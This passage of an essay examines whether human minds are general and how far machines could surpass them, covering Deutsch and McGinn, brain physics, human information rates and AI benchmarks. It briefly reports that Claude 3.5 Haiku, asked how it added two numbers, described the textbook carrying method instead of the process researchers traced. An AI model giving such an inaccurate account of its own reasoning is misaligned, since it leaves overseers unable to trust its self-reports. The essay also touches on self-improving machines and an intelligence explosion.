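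Whether this counts as her own ability depends on whether we are measuring her brain alone or a person with everything her society can give her. The same ambiguity affects Hassabis's point about chess and jumbo jets, since no one invented the 747 alone.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes the strongest case for human generality. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can understand.

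1. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process, including the thinking of any mind.
2. A person with enough time and something to write on can do whatever a universal computer can.
3. People understand things by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and this method works on every subject that can be explained at all.
4. So a person with enough time and memory can understand whatever any other mind can.
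5. So other minds can be better than ours only in speed and memory, and people can get more of both from technology.

Deutsch argued for premise 1 in a 1985 paper, and most physicists would accept it at least as a good approximation. The physicist Roger Penrose is a well-known exception, because he thinks human understanding involves something no computer can do. Premise 2 is safe for the reasons Turing gave.

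These two premises imply that a person could run another mind's program, but not that the person would understand it. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle made this point about computers by imagining a man who follows a rule book to answer questions in Chinese without knowing what any of the symbols mean. Similarly, someone who worked through the program of a much better physicist by hand would eventually write down a correct theory, but might not understand it at all.

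So the argument depends on premise 3. Deutsch supports it by comparing explanation with other systems that suddenly became universal. With Roman numerals, people needed new symbols as numbers grew. With ten digits and a rule about their position, they could write every whole number, and no later system could write more. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain also becomes universal at some threshold, and that people have passed it. He adds that if part of the world were beyond human explanation, believing in it would be no better than believing in magic.

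The comparison makes premise 3 easier to believe but doesn't prove it. Turing proved mathematically that universal machines exist, but nobody has done the same for universal explainers. It is also hard to say which people are past the threshold, since many adults never become comfortable with decimals. Defenders of universality reply that these adults would learn them with unlimited time, good tutors and enough interest. That may be true, but nobody has tested it. The last part of Deutsch's argument also seems wrong, because something can be beyond a creature's understanding without being magic, as electricity is for mice.

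There is also a gap between premise 3 and the conclusion. Minds may differ in how good their first guesses are, which isn't a matter of speed or memory. Suppose one physicist's hunches leave her a thousand theories to test, while a colleague without those hunches has to make another 20 yes-or-no choices blindly. He has about a million times as many theories to test. Deutsch could reply that good hunches are a kind of knowledge, which the colleague could learn. But the colleague would have to find that knowledge first, and he might need good hunches to do it.

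### Questions that may be closed to us

The philosopher Colin McGinn reached the opposite conclusion in "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989). He called a mind "cognitively closed" to some feature of the world if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that feature. Monkeys, for example, can never grasp the concept of an electron. McGinn saw no reason why humans should be the first species without such limits.

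McGinn thought the human mind was too limited to ever understand how the brain produces consciousness. We observe our experiences through introspection and the brain's cells and chemistry by examining it, but neither method shows us both the brain and experience. He argued that we can't infer the connection either, because when scientists infer something hidden from what they see in the brain, they introduce only what they need to explain more of the same kind of evidence. He still thought that the connection was perfectly natural, and that a differently built mind might find it easy to understand.

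McGinn's step about inference looks weak. Physicists inferred electron spin from dial readings, although it is unlike anything anyone has seen, and they can use it to predict some measurements to about twelve digits. If inference can reach that far beyond observation, McGinn needs a better reason to think it cannot reach consciousness.

Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with monkeys. A monkey that can't understand the answer to a question about electrons can't understand the question either, so it is never puzzled, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to have argued about it for centuries. This difference is real, and it suggests that language lets people think about questions that other animals can't. But it doesn't show that people can answer every question they can ask. It also isn't evidence about questions that nobody has ever thought of, and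 Goldfeder and colleagues are at least right that a person who couldn't understand one of those would feel just as general as she does now.

Deutsch and McGinn disagree about a fact that is hard to test. If someone explained consciousness, McGinn would be wrong about his example but could still be right about closure. If nobody ever explains it, Deutsch can say that people need more time. A machine that made discoveries people could confirm but never understand, even after long teaching, would be evidence against Deutsch, provided it was clear that the explanations weren't just too long.

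At least one mathematical proof is already too long for a person to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues proved that anyone who colours the whole numbers up to 7,825 red or blue must give the same colour to three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* for which *a*² + *b*² = *c*². (Up to 7,824 it is possible to avoid this.) Their computer-generated proof took up 200 terabytes, which would take about six million years to read at one character a second. Each step is easy, so this isn't cognitive closure in McGinn's sense. But the computer proved the result by checking an enormous number of cases, and there may be no short explanation for either people or computers to find.

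### When slower means never

Even if Deutsch's conclusion is right, minds could differ more than the word "only" suggests. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published the first attempt to forecast weather by calculation. He spent about six weeks working out by hand how conditions in a small part of Europe had changed over six hours. The answer was badly wrong, mostly because of how he had prepared the data, but the method was sound, and weather services now use methods developed from it. He estimated that 64,000 people would have to calculate together just to keep pace with the world's weather.

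Richardson understood how to forecast the weather. His only disadvantage compared with a modern computer was speed, but he was too slow to finish a forecast in time for it to be useful. The gap in speed has grown since. Someone who carries out one simple operation a second would need about 32 years, without sleep, to do what a slow modern processor does in one second. Carlsen could in principle play as well as a chess program by following its instructions on paper, but at that rate he would need about 1,900 years to work out a move that takes the program a minute.

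Differences in accuracy are easier to overcome. Someone who gets each step of a calculation right 99% of the time has about a one in 23,000 chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake. But suppose she does each step twice and starts the step again whenever the results differ. If her mistakes are independent, she accepts a wrong result at most about once in 10,000 steps, and completes the whole calculation correctly about 90% of the time. She has exchanged time for accuracy, as Deutsch would expect. Paper similarly lets her exchange time for memory, although she still can't think about everything on the page at once.

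A person can make up for several of her weaknesses by taking longer, though she may run out of time. A chimpanzee is limited in a different way, since it would not build a rocket even if it had a million years to try. People who believe in human universality are right to insist on this distinction, but it does little to support using the brain as a ceiling. A mind that could do in an afternoon what would take us billions of years would be far beyond us for all practical purposes, whether or not the difference is one of kind.

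### What reading and arithmetic show

Goldfeder and colleagues describe people as extremely good at adapting "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Reading and arithmetic are difficult cases for this view, because both are too recent for humans to have evolved to do them. Yet most children learn to decode print within a couple of years, and Indian market traders learn to do quick mental arithmetic without much help from school.

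Reading is weaker evidence of generality than it looks, though, because people may have chosen letter shapes to suit their brains. A script that brains could not learn would have died out. The same is true of most things people teach each other, including chess, so a list of human achievements will always make the brain look more adaptable than it is. If neuronal recycling is right, people may be unable to learn skills that have no older circuit to build on, and we would hardly notice, because nobody teaches them.

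Arithmetic is better evidence because people could choose their numerals and methods but not the answers. Seven times eight is 56, even though human memory is poorly suited to such facts. People learned to multiply anyway, by breaking the problem into steps small enough for a brain to manage. Human generality seems to work this way in practice. A person who lacks a fast circuit for a task can often still do it, more slowly, by following a list of instructions.

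The best evidence for specialisation is how much effort people need for tasks like arithmetic. A brain that performs a billion operations to see the page takes a minute to find 47 × 86. If brains were equally suited to all problems with simple solutions, there would be no such gap. Where steps 1 and 2 of the argument from training hold, they therefore show that people are much better suited to some tasks than to others, but not that people are confined to those tasks. Schooling works at least to some extent, which suggests that they are not.

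### Words and facts

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". Both accept that brains are finite, that learners need assumptions, that chess programs beat Magnus Carlsen, and that people can learn an impressive range of skills. LeCun rejects the word because that range is a tiny part of everything possible, while Hassabis uses it because the range is much wider than anything else in nature. They could agree on exactly which tasks humans can learn and still disagree about whether to call human minds general.

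The term "AGI" causes the same trouble. Erika Johnson reports that four scholars at the University of California, San Diego, think current language models already qualify by reasonable standards, but LeCun says such models aren't intelligent at all, because intelligence is what you do when you don't know what to do. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* also quotes Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, who thinks he would have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. They all have access to much the same facts about what the models can do.

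Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the term "artificial general intelligence" with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outdo people at anything they can do and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Their definition avoids the word "general", but it still uses human performance as a benchmark, and they don't specify what makes a task useful. If "useful" means useful to people, the definition also depends on human concerns.

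Goldfeder and colleagues' advice to build specialists raises the factual question of how much a system loses by learning many things. They expect that a program for predicting the shapes of proteins will always beat one that also has to fold laundry, because the second has to divide its resources. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, and cases in which training a network on one task made it worse at another. But Goldblum and colleagues point out that a single type of network now handles language, images and other data that once needed separate designs. Learning to read also seems to take very little away from children's other abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system could do well by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. A brain does something like that, so a mind could be made of specialists and still be general.

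The other factual question is how quickly people learn tasks that weren't chosen to suit them. Most tests don't measure this. Even the ARC-AGI-3 games depend on ideas that probably come naturally to every child. Dubey and colleagues came closer to measuring it when they redrew a video game to look unfamiliar. People were so much slower at the redrawn game that most of their speed at the original must have come from knowing what kind of world to expect, at least in that game.

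## Why did evolution stop here, and is the brain near a physical limit?

A person who can learn almost anything may still be far worse at it than some other mind. Step 4 of the argument from training is that brains are not near the limit of possible intelligence, but humans' poor arithmetic supports only a weak version of that claim. The stronger version depends on why human brains stopped improving where they did, and on what physics allows.

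### A long wait for the first farmers

Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Science AMA series* that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks we fill that role because we got there first, not because we are especially well suited to it.

The argument is roughly that our ancestors became more intelligent in small steps until they were just clever enough to start a civilisation. Civilisations develop over thousands of years, while evolution usually needs much longer to change a brain substantially. So by the time people were building computers, their brains had hardly improved beyond the minimum needed for civilisation.

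This argument works only if civilisation began soon after people became capable of it. The oldest known fossils of our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, and those people had brains about as large as ours. Farming began about 12,000 years ago. People with brains of modern size therefore spent about 96% of their history, or more than 11,000 generations, without farming. Natural selection can change a species a good deal in that time.

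Perhaps early human brains weren't yet capable of farming. In 2018 Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that the braincase reached its present round shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. But people in the Middle East, China, Mexico and New Guinea all took up farming independently, and the ancestors of New Guineans had separated from the others by about 50,000 years ago. Unless the necessary ability evolved several times, their common ancestors already had it, and their descendants didn't start farming for another 40,000 years or so.

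Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the climate of the last ice age was too dry and changeable for farming. That would explain why several peoples began farming within a few thousand years of each other once the ice retreated. But climate can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier warm period began about 130,000 years ago and lasted more than 10,000 years, and nobody seems to have farmed then. People at that time may have had less capable brains, or they may only have lacked know-how that later generations built up.

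The long wait undermines Bostrom's reasoning more than his conclusion. If brains didn't improve during the wait, people were clever enough to farm long before they did. Still, "stupidest possible" is too strong. If people needed better weather and more know-how before they could farm, a slightly duller species might have managed it too, given a longer warm spell. But being first is no evidence of being best, just as the first fish to breathe air presumably did it poorly. We can't infer from this how much better than ours a mind could be.

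### Why evolution need not produce the best mind

Natural selection favours animals that leave more surviving offspring, so it favours a better brain only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which are large. According to *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 *Scientific American* article by the science writer Douglas Fox, the brain makes up 2% of a person's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest, and 65% in newborns. A larger head also makes birth more difficult.

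Some improvements may also do harm elsewhere in the mind. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that such trade-offs are why people aren't cleverer already. Drugs such as Ritalin help people who concentrate poorly, but people who already concentrate well can do worse on them. Too much concentration can be harmful in driving, for example, because someone who attends too closely to the car in front may miss a child at the kerb. An exceptional memory may have drawbacks too. Luria, who interviewed the Uzbek farmers, also studied Solomon Shereshevsky, who could recall long lists years after hearing them. He found faces hard to recognise because their expressions kept changing.

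Trade-offs like these can't explain everything about human limits, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every strength required a weakness elsewhere, we would expect the opposite.

In 2009 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed a test for claims that some human trait could be better, which is to ask why people haven't already evolved the improvement. A good answer might be that circumstances have changed since the trait evolved, or that we now want something other than more offspring. It might also be that evolution couldn't produce the change, for example because every small step in that direction would have been harmful. Without such an answer, they think we should suspect a hidden drawback.

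A larger brain does fairly well on this test. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so one a fifth larger would need roughly 4 more, or about 80 kilocalories a day, which is less than a banana provides. That might have mattered a great deal to someone who often went hungry, but it would matter very little to most people today. Surgeons can also now deliver a baby whose head is too large for its mother's pelvis. Better arithmetic passes even more easily, because hardly anyone needed exact arithmetic until recently. A pill meant to sharpen everyone's attention would do worse, because hunters needed sharp attention as much as office workers do.

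Many of these trade-offs don't apply to a machine. Its size isn't limited by the width of a pelvis, or its energy supply by what one body can eat. Engineers can also give it an exact memory for telephone numbers and a separate system that recognises faces by their general similarity, so that neither interferes with the other. Machines have their own trade-offs. A larger language model takes more computation to run, and a network that learns a new task can lose its ability to do an old one. But engineers can often solve such problems by buying more chips and electricity.

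### Building a better brain out of neurons

Fox describes physical obstacles that would have made it hard to improve a brain made of neurons, even if evolution had strongly favoured intelligence and food had been plentiful.

The obvious way to improve a brain is to add neurons. In most mammals, however, larger brains have larger neurons, which sit further apart and connect less well. A cow's brain is well over a hundred times larger than a mouse's, yet the cow is no cleverer. Primates largely avoid this problem because most of their neurons stay small as the brain gets larger. Humans fit about 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain would have to weigh 45 kilograms to hold as many.

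Even small neurons take up space, so adding more of them lengthens the connections and the delays. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width raises its speed by only about 40% and doubles the energy it uses. At that rate, doubling the speed requires a fibre about four times as wide, which uses four times the energy and takes up sixteen times the space. The extra bulk pushes other parts of the brain further apart, which lengthens the connections again.

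A brain can save wiring if it consists of regions that work mostly on their own. Larger brains do have more specialised regions, and the neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks this is mainly a way of coping with poor connections, not a sign of intelligence. Having fewer long connections may also be a drawback. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people with more direct routes between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that long connections contribute to intelligence.

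The other approach is to make the fibres thinner, so that more fit into the same space. Nerve cells produce their signals by opening tiny valves called ion channels, which let charged particles through. The channels are so small that heat sometimes opens them at random. A fibre less than about 150 to 200 nanometres across has so few channels that one opening by chance can set off a false signal. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably already fire about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than a hundred. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but they would need more energy to open.

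Every improvement to one part of the design therefore makes another worse. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist whose group calculated the limit on thin fibres, doubts that the brain as a whole has a hard limit. He expects each addition to bring less benefit than the one before.

The brain researcher Gerhard Roth notes that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have much the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, though their brains look very different. Fox suggests that evolution may therefore have found a design with little room for improvement. But all these animals build their circuits from the same kind of cell, so the similarity shows at most that these circuits are a good way to arrange neurons.

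### Limits of neurons and limits of matter

The limits on neurons need not apply to other things that could think. A nerve signal travelling at 75 metres a second takes about two milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light in a glass fibre travels about 400 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could send a signal from one side to the other as quickly as the brain does.

Noise also affects small electronic parts. In 2011 the transistors in the newest chips measured 22 nanometres, and Fox expected serious trouble at about 10, where the presence or absence of a single boron atom would change how a transistor behaves. But he pointed out that engineers can start again with a new design, while evolution has to modify parts that animals have used for half a billion years. Since then, chipmakers have changed the shape of the transistor and fitted more than ten times as many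 into the same area.

The brain's energy use is the best reason to think it might be close to a physical limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo claim in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* that the brain has almost reached this limit. They estimate the brain's minimum at 2.37 watts and say it uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, or 1.26 times the minimum. They say computers use about a billion times their own minimum.

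This result depends almost entirely on what counts as erasing information. A minimum of 2.37 watts corresponds to erasing about 8 × 10²⁰ bits a second. Ma and Guo get this number by treating each new stretch of a neuron's changing voltage as erasing the previous one. The number is far smaller if we count only the information that neurons send to each other. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex sends about 10 bits a second. At that rate, a hundred billion neurons would send 10¹² bits a second, for which the minimum is about three billionths of a watt. The brain would then use a billion times more energy than the minimum, as Ma and Guo say computers do. They describe their estimate as only a rough reference, and it is too uncertain to show that the brain is near a physical limit.

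### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate the same figure, 10 bits a second, for a whole person. They calculated it from a century of experiments and records, and typing is their simplest example.

An advanced typist copies about 120 words a minute, or two words a second. With five letters to a word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. If she were choosing among 32 equally likely keys each time, every keystroke would carry 5 bits, because it takes five yes-or-no questions to pick one thing out of 32. But English is very predictable, and most readers could supply the last letter of "keyboar". In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that a letter of English carries only about 1 bit once we allow for this. So the typist's rate is

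$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{second}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{letters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{letter}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}$$

In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister explained this as the number of different strings of letters she could type in the next second, which is about a thousand. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one string from 1,024.

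Typists might be slow only because of their fingers, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats that mainly require taking in information.

| Feat | Information | Time spent looking | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising a list of 0s and 1s | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

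These are the best performances in the world or close to it, and none of them is much faster than typing. Some of their other figures are higher, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so "about 10" means between 5 and 50. Pointing with a mouse is at the bottom of this range, at about 5 to 6 bits a second in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

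The senses take in far more. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second. Each eye has about six million cones, which together can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, roughly a hundred million times the typist's output.

That ratio is large partly because of how Zheng and Meister count. For the typist, they remove everything predictable, but for the eye they add up the full capacity of every cone, although neighbouring cones usually receive nearly the same light. They estimate that the optic nerve carries at most a tenth as much information as the cones do. A fairer comparison would give a smaller ratio, though still a very large one.

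Other critics think 10 bits a second is too low for the person. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a stake in the answer, estimated about 465 bits a second for posture alone, based on 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, updated ten times a second. But this treats every position as equally likely at every moment, just as counting 5 bits per keystroke treats every key as equally likely. A knee that is half bent now will almost certainly be close to half bent a tenth of a second later.

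*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) offers a better explanation for the low rate. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn. The solver's fingers, spinal cord and sense of touch, and the cube's own mechanism, handle the details of each turn. The estimate counts only the decisions. Jiang adds that there might be a faster inner stream of plans that never shows in behaviour, but nobody has measured one.

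Zheng and Meister think people are slow because they can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although anyone who could examine thousands at once would have a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that human thought may have inherited this limit from the first nervous systems, which steered small sea creatures towards food, since an animal in one place can take only one path. This is speculative, but if it's right, the brain thinks serially because of its history and not because physics requires it.

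That would support step 4, since a mind that could follow a thousand trains of thought would be better than ours at many things. But the figure of 10 bits a second measures how fast people make choices, not how good those choices are. A chess player usually has about 30 legal moves, so her choice carries about 5 bits whether she is a beginner or a world champion.

### What machines might do better

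In a 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon listed the advantages that a machine mind might have over a brain. The researcher Kaj Sotala published a similar list the same year. For the main items, engineers have often demonstrated only part of the claimed advantage.

| Advantage | Established | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Signals in machines travel millions of times faster than in nerves | A machine mind would think millions of times faster |
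| Size | A machine can fill a building, and its owners can add to it | Intelligence keeps rising as the machine grows |
| Exact memory | Computers store data and return it unchanged | Exact memory leads to much better judgement |
| Copying | Anyone with the files can copy a trained model | A million copies achieve far more than a few |
| Self-editing | Developers can change a model and test the result | A machine can keep making itself more intelligent |

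Fast signals would matter most for thinking that has to happen in sequence. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so when someone recognises a face in half a second, her brain can have completed only about a hundred sequential steps. A processor completes billions of steps a second. But faster parts don't make a mind proportionally faster, because it may need far more steps. Language models run on such processors and can still take minutes to answer a hard question.

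Exact memory is well established in computers but less so in AI. A language model stores most of what it has learned in its connections, much as a brain does, and it sometimes misquotes text from its training data. It can look up the exact text in a file, but a person can do the same with a phone. People may not be short of storage anyway. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would gather less than 4 gigabytes, while the brain's connections could hold up to about 50 terabytes.

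Copying is the most clearly useful advantage, since a copy starts with the skills of the original, while each person has to learn every skill from scratch. But copies also share blind spots. Groups of people did well on Wason's card task by arguing, and identical copies might disagree less and so gain less from arguing.

Self-editing is the most speculative of the five. People can't rewire their own neurons at will, but a program that can edit itself could in principle start the kind of intelligence explosion that Chollet thinks impossible. How far this goes depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If the first improvement makes the machine 10% better and each later gain is half as large as the one before, the machine levels off at about 21% better than it began. If every gain is 10%, it is more than two and a half times as good after ten rounds and keeps improving. Forethought's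 *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past progress that such feedback could outweigh diminishing returns once AI does all the research itself. AI companies already use AI systems to write code and produce training data, but human researchers have been part of that process so far, and the trend could change when they no longer are.

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* repeats Bostrom's distinction between minds faster than ours, groups of minds that together outperform us, and single minds of better quality. The established advantages mostly help with speed and the number of minds. The listed advantages that would improve quality are size and self-editing, and the case for those is more conjectural. But a large enough difference in speed can matter as much as one in quality, as with Richardson's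 weather forecast.

### Would it be a coincidence?

The philosopher David Chalmers made a more general case for step 4 in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). It goes roughly like this:

1. The laws of physics and the principles of computation may set an upper limit on intelligence.
2. Nothing we know about them suggests that the limit is close to the human level.
3. Evolution produced human intelligence only recently, so it would be surprising if it had just happened to reach the limit.
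4. So human intelligence is probably not close to the limit.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Finding evolution at the limit would be surprising only if the limit had nothing to do with where evolution stopped. A ball that rolls across a room and comes to rest against the wall is there because the wall stopped it. Brain size in the human line roughly tripled over about three million years and then levelled off, which is what we would expect if evolution had reached a limit. So the fact that human intelligence is recent doesn't show that it is far from a limit.

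The argument is easier to defend if it starts from the likely constraints on evolution, which are food, childbirth, and the delays and noise in nerve fibres. These limits apply to brains made of neurons inside an animal's body. Human intelligence could be close to the limit for any mind only if slow, noisy cells in a skull could think about as well as anything physics allows. That is very hard to believe when signals can travel millions of times faster in other materials. Chalmers's conclusion is therefore probably right, but the evidence for it comes more from physics and engineering than from the timing of human evolution.

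Better materials would not remove every limit, because some things are too unpredictable for any mind to foresee far ahead. Sotala accepts this, but he points out that it doesn't show that people are close to such limits. How close they are must vary by task. A careful ten-year-old plays noughts and crosses as well as any possible mind could, but she is nowhere near the limit at multiplication.

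## How far have machines gone beyond people?

Step 5 of the argument from training is that engineers can build far better minds than ours. Nobody has built one that is better at everything, so this section compares machines with people task by task. It starts with the skills people spend years learning at school, because the argument starts with them.

### Reading and arithmetic

In 2016 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford University released a test of more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia. People gave exactly the expected answer about 82.3% of the time. In January 2018 a program from Alibaba scored 82.4%, and newspapers announced that machines now read better than people. But in 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested 16 earlier programs after adding a misleading sentence to each passage. The programs' average score fell from 75% to 36% on a slightly more lenient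 measure, while people's scores fell much less. The programs had apparently learned to look for phrases that resembled an answer.

Later models read far better. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing part of the SAT, an American college entrance test, ahead of about 93% of test-takers. But tests like this can't show a large lead over good readers, because someone who understands a passage gets nearly every question right.

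Machines can take in far more text than people can in the same time. Google's Gemini 1.5, released in 2024, could take in about 750,000 words at once and answer questions about them a minute or so later. An adult reading 240 words a minute would need about 52 hours to read that much. But that year Marzena Karpinska and colleagues gave models whole novels, with pairs of claims about each book, one true and one false. The best model, GPT-4o, judged both claims correctly for 56% of the pairs, while people who had read the books managed 97%. Later models have done better, but the ability to take in a book quickly does not guarantee understanding it.

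Machines lead people by more in arithmetic than in any other trained skill, and most of that lead is decades old. In 2025 Guinness World Records credited Aaryan Shukla, an Indian teenager, with multiplying ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in his head in 2 minutes 35 seconds, or about 15 seconds each. A laptop can do several billion such multiplications a second, so it is tens of billions of times faster.

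Language models are much worse at arithmetic without a calculator. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. Newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps a great deal. In early 2025 Yuntian Deng found that OpenAI's o3-mini could usually multiply numbers of up to about 13 digits.

These models are at least as wasteful as Moravec thought the brain was. Llama 3.1 405B performs about two operations for each of its 405 billion connections every time it produces a token, so it needs more than a trillion operations to write the answer to 47 × 86. A pocket calculator needs a few hundred at most. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of connections computed the approximate size of the answer, and another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers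 asked the model how it had reached 95, its reply described the textbook method of carrying the one, not the process they had traced.

So a system can perform a vast amount of computation and still be poor at arithmetic if its training shaped it for something else. This is the explanation in step 3 for why people are poor at arithmetic, and seeing the same thing in a machine gives it some support.

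### Puzzles and biases

Within a few years, language models went from making human-like mistakes on reasoning puzzles with an agreed answer to scoring nearly perfectly. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new versions of the bat-and-ball question and similar puzzles, because models could have memorised the originals. GPT-3 usually gave the tempting wrong answer, as people do. GPT-4 got almost all of them right, far more than the students who took the original test.

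Language models performed more like people on Wason's card task. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that the models often chose the wrong cards, but did better when the rule described a realistic situation, as people do.

Problems without a single right answer are harder for the models. In 2025 Yang Chen and colleagues published tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 18 biases known from research on human decisions, and the models showed human-like biases in nearly half of the tests. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 when a problem had a mathematical solution, but more biased on some questions of judgement.

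The same year, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave people and several models moral dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, where omission bias is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. Unlike the human participants, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so they could give opposite advice about the same case depending on whether the question was about acting or not acting.

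These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may not have these faults. Still, the studies suggest that models are far better than people at one kind of rationality, applying a known rule, but have not been shown to be better at another, giving consistent advice.

### Chess, mathematics and research

Chess has the best scale for measuring a margin over the best people. Players gain or lose rating points according to their results, and the difference between two ratings gives the score to expect when they meet:

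$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here R is a player's rating, and E is A's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any person has had. The program Stockfish is rated roughly 3650 on one of the main lists for computers. With a rating gap of 768, Carlsen at his best could expect about 1.2 points from 100 games, or two or three draws and no wins. This estimate is approximate because programs earn their ratings by playing each other.

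*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay about resistance to the idea of superhuman machines, recalls how confident people were that machines wouldn't surpass them. In 1996 the chess master David Levy predicted that Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0, and said he would stake his life on it. Kasparov won that match 4–2 but lost the rematch in 1997. He then promoted chess played with a computer's help, and argued for years that a human and computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. According to the essay, the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

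Machines have improved at mathematics more recently and much faster. FrontierMath is a set of problems that Epoch AI collected from mathematicians, and its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The score should be treated with some caution because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the original problems. The people who wrote the problems also made mistakes, and the correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

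In 2025 the best AI systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, 7 of the 666 contestants got full marks, and AI companies say their systems did too. This puts machines level with the best teenagers on that test, but it can't show how far ahead they are, because nobody can score more than full marks. Solving open problems is better evidence. For example, *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

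Research with no clear endpoint is still much harder for machines. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the studies with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and stronger models have appeared since. But an agent that can run every experiment and still not produce an acceptable paper presumably lacks some of a good researcher's judgement.

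Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argued that no single machine would outperform people at everything they do. He compared this with physical work, where machines as a class outperform us at running, lifting and cutting, but no one machine beats an average person at everything. That remains true, since no machine can do all the housework an average person can. He also expected a "do everything" mind to be worse than specialists at each task, and specialized programs are still better at chess. But he underestimated how much one system could do, since the same model can now solve research-level mathematics and learn unfamiliar games.

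### Where there is little room above people

Kelly also asked what evidence we have that humans aren't the limit of intelligence. Machines already outperform people at arithmetic and chess, so we aren't the limit there. But some tasks depend so much on chance that nobody, however clever, could do much better than people already do.

Suppose a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows this and says 70% before every toss will average a Brier score of 0.42, where lower is better. Someone who wrongly thinks the chance is 60% will average 0.44. A much more intelligent forecaster would still average 0.42, unless it could measure how each toss begins.

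Sotala describes an argument that much of the world is like this. A forecaster's initial errors grow as she looks further ahead, so longer forecasts need exponentially more data. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, forecasting two days further with the same accuracy requires halving the initial error. Halving it by averaging independent measurements takes four times as many measurements, so forecasting ten days further would take 4⁵, or about a thousand, times as many. Past a certain point, extra intelligence would therefore bring very little benefit.

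But as Sotala says, the existence of such limits doesn't mean that people are anywhere near them. Weather is a good example. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit for weather forecasts at about 15 days, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Someone looking at the sky can hardly forecast beyond tomorrow.

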